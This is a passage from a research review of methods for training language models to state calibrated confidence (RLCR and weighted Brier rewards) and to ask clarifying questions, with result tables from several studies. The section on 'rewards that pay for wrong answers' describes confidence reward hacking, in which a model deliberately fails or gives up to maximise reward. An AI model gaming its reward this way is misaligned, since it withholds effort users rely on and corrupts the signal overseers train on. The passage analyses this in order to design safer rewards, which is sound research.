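|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |
| Mathematics | None (base model) | 56.1 | 39 | 47.8 | 45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9 | 26 | 52.5 | 49 |
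| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7 | 10 | 50.9 | 25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. In MIT EECS's news article *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. The table supports this only for questions outside the training subjects. On the training subjects, the models trained on correctness alone stated nearly full confidence every time, but their calibration error still fell because their accuracy rose.

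The RLCR confidence ratings were more accurate on average than for individual answers. On HotpotQA, a correct answer had a 69% chance of getting a higher rating than a wrong one, compared with 50% if the ratings were random.

The RLCR model's written analysis of its uncertainty accounts for only part of its gain in calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the model to skip this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 3 to 9 points. When they asked the model trained on correctness alone to write such an analysis, its error fell only from 37 to 34.

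### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The balance between correctness and calibration matters because a model rewarded only with the negative Brier score, $-(q-y)^2$, could earn the maximum of 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

Adding a reward for correctness isn't always enough to prevent it. Suppose the Brier penalty has weight $k$, so that RLCR is the case $k=1$. An honest model then expects to earn

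$$p-k\,p(1-p)$$

With $k=2$, if a model has a 20% chance of being right, the expected reward for an honest attempt is −0.12, while failing on purpose would give 0. Failing on purpose gives the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below 50%. With $k=1$, the expected reward for the same honest attempt is 0.04, so trying is still worthwhile.

Tan and colleagues prove which rewards are safe in general. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. A safe reward must meet three conditions:

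- Higher confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.
- Stating the true chance of being right gives the best expected reward.
- That best expected reward never falls as the chance of being right rises.

For smooth rewards, all three hold exactly when $f'(c)/(c-1)=g'(c)/c\le 0$ at every confidence level and, as confidence approaches zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. The weighted Brier reward meets this last requirement only when $k\le 1$. A logarithmic penalty fails it because the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero.

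They tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several sets of questions. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
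| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With a weight of 2, the model lost 16% of its correct answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, as the theory predicts. It sometimes replied "Unknown" with zero confidence, so it was giving up on questions rather than making up false answers. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on a difficult mathematics set but did little harm on an easier one.

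Even a safe reward may give a model little reason to attempt hard questions. Under RLCR, raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under the plain reward. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) notes that RLCR's lowest reward for a correct answer equals its highest for a wrong one. The paper's alternative reward gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) adds a bonus for solving questions the model used to always fail, and a penalty for failing those it used to always solve.

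Later tests suggest that RLCR can reduce accuracy outside the training subject. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics. It scored 42.8% on GPQA-Diamond after RLCR and 59.9% after training on correctness alone, though a 7-billion-parameter model showed no such loss. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with another 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 37.6% after RLCR against 47.6%. The theorem describes the best possible behaviour under the reward, and training may not reach it.

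### Honest ratings of early answers

A model can accurately report its uncertainty about an answer it fixed at the start. In the car-wash example, it could choose walking in its first line, defend that choice and then state 60% confidence. If answers like this are right 60% of the time, there is no miscalibration for RLCR to correct. RLCR's reward, like a plain outcome reward, doesn't depend on when the model reached its answer.

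RLCR gives a model an incentive to keep checking its answers. Suppose the model estimates that each answer has a 60% chance of being right, so its expected reward is 0.36 ($0.6^2$) per answer. If further reasoning could sort the answers into two equal groups with chances of 90% and 30%, the average expected reward would rise to 0.45, the mean of $0.9^2$ and $0.3^2$. But this gain comes from better confidence ratings, and the model could get it without revising any answers.

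Damani and colleagues remark that a model typically commits to an answer during its chain of thought, which they use to explain why the probability of the tokens in the final answer was too high to be a good measure of confidence. They did not measure when their models committed.

The best evidence that these rewards can leave the reasoning unchanged comes from *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026). For a stated confidence $q$, the reward is $2q-q^2$ if the answer is correct and $-q^2$ if it is wrong, which is RLCR in another notation. On factual questions, the share of wrong answers with confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Training mainly changed the token probabilities for the digit that states the confidence, and the reasoning tokens were largely unaffected. This suggests that training changed what the model reported rather than how it reached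 its answer, although Guo and colleagues did not check this with forced answering.

Some methods build in this separation. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that training for accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict between the two. Finlay and colleagues describe its method as applying the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. Such a reward cannot directly make a model delay committing to an answer.

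Finlay and colleagues asked the model for a confidence rating before it reasoned and again after it answered. They trained the first rating to match the model's success rate on the question and the second to match whether that answer was correct. On question sets outside the training subject, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its rating by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowered it by an average of 3.6 points when it was wrong. A model can predict that it will solve a problem before it has an answer, so these small changes don't show that it had already chosen one.

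Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. A correct answer earned 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Under these rewards, using the marker raises the expected reward when the chance of being right is below about 57%. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. The first marker could appear anywhere in the response, and Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model raises doubts before it commits, but a model may also write a marker after it has settled on an answer, and the marker's position alone can't rule this out. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses with a properly completed answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%, which could explain much of that gain.

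Wang and colleagues came closest to measuring commitment. They stopped the reasoning at fixed lengths, forced the model to answer, and trained a probe to predict whether each forced answer would be correct. The reward is higher when the probe gives a high probability of correctness at stopping points where most forced answers are right, and a low one where most are wrong. A chain that holds a wrong answer throughout is therefore penalised if the probe gives that answer a high probability, whereas progressive confidence shaping would not penalise it.

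The paper reports how many forced answers were correct at each length, but not when each chain's answer stopped changing. It also reports that ordinary outcome training made the model write fewer phrases of self-correction on AIME 2025 problems, while the paper's own method largely preserved them. Fewer such phrases could mean weaker revision or fewer mistakes to correct.

### Preference labels that wait for the user's reply

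A confidence rating doesn't help much when the model has misunderstood the question. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that models rarely ask what a user means because raters usually judge only the next reply. A complete answer that assumes one meaning may look better to a rater than a question that doesn't yet give the user an answer.

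Suppose two users ask the same question about football, one meaning soccer and the other American football. A direct answer about soccer satisfies only the first user, who might well prefer it to a clarifying question. If the model asks which game they mean, it can satisfy both. Judging the replies by how the conversation ends therefore changes the preferred reply from the direct answer to the clarifying question.

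Zhang and colleagues used this idea to label preference pairs automatically. They took factual questions that several people had answered and treated each answer as the one a simulated user wanted. A language model wrote the users' replies to each clarifying question, and the model in training then gave its final answer. They preferred the response that gave the most users the answer they wanted, and chose the direct answer when there was a tie.

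They fine-tuned three base models to ask clarifying questions, then trained them further with DPO on preference pairs. For comparison, they labelled the pairs with Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million judgements of single replies. The table shows F1 scores on 1,960 test questions, which combine the share of expected answers a model gave with the share of its answers that were right.

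| Base model | Direct answer | Clarifying, SFT only | DPO, single-reply labels | DPO, later-turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Models trained on labels based on later turns scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than models trained on single-reply labels. But the models in the last three columns always asked a question, so the comparison shows only that training on later-turn labels improves the questions models ask. The comparison doesn't test whether raters who see one reply prefer direct answers, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure human raters' choices.

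The simulated users may also have made clarifying questions look more useful than they are. Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues think clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. Another explanation is that the simulated users knew the answer they wanted and gave hints. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer itself, but this filter wouldn't catch subtler hints.

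Another version could choose between answering and asking a clarifying question. With Llama 2, training on later turns raised its score from 21.3 to 24.3, and it answered 44% of questions directly. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% expected by chance. It was better at identifying when a direct answer would be both appropriate and correct (61.9% against 55.4%).

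Later work rewards the questions more precisely. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each clarifying question for how well it draws out the missing fact, and adds a separate bonus at the end to teach the model when to ask. It contrasts this with UserRL, a 2025 method that rewards only the outcome of a conversation and so can't identify which question helped. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) extends the training to open-domain conversations.

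Zhang and colleagues' models responded with an answer or a question without a chain of thought, so their experiment can't show when a model commits during reasoning. A model that asks a question may still have a favoured answer. Asking first keeps that answer out of the conversation, which could make it easier for the model to drop. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma changed its answer less than half as often when it could see its earlier answer.
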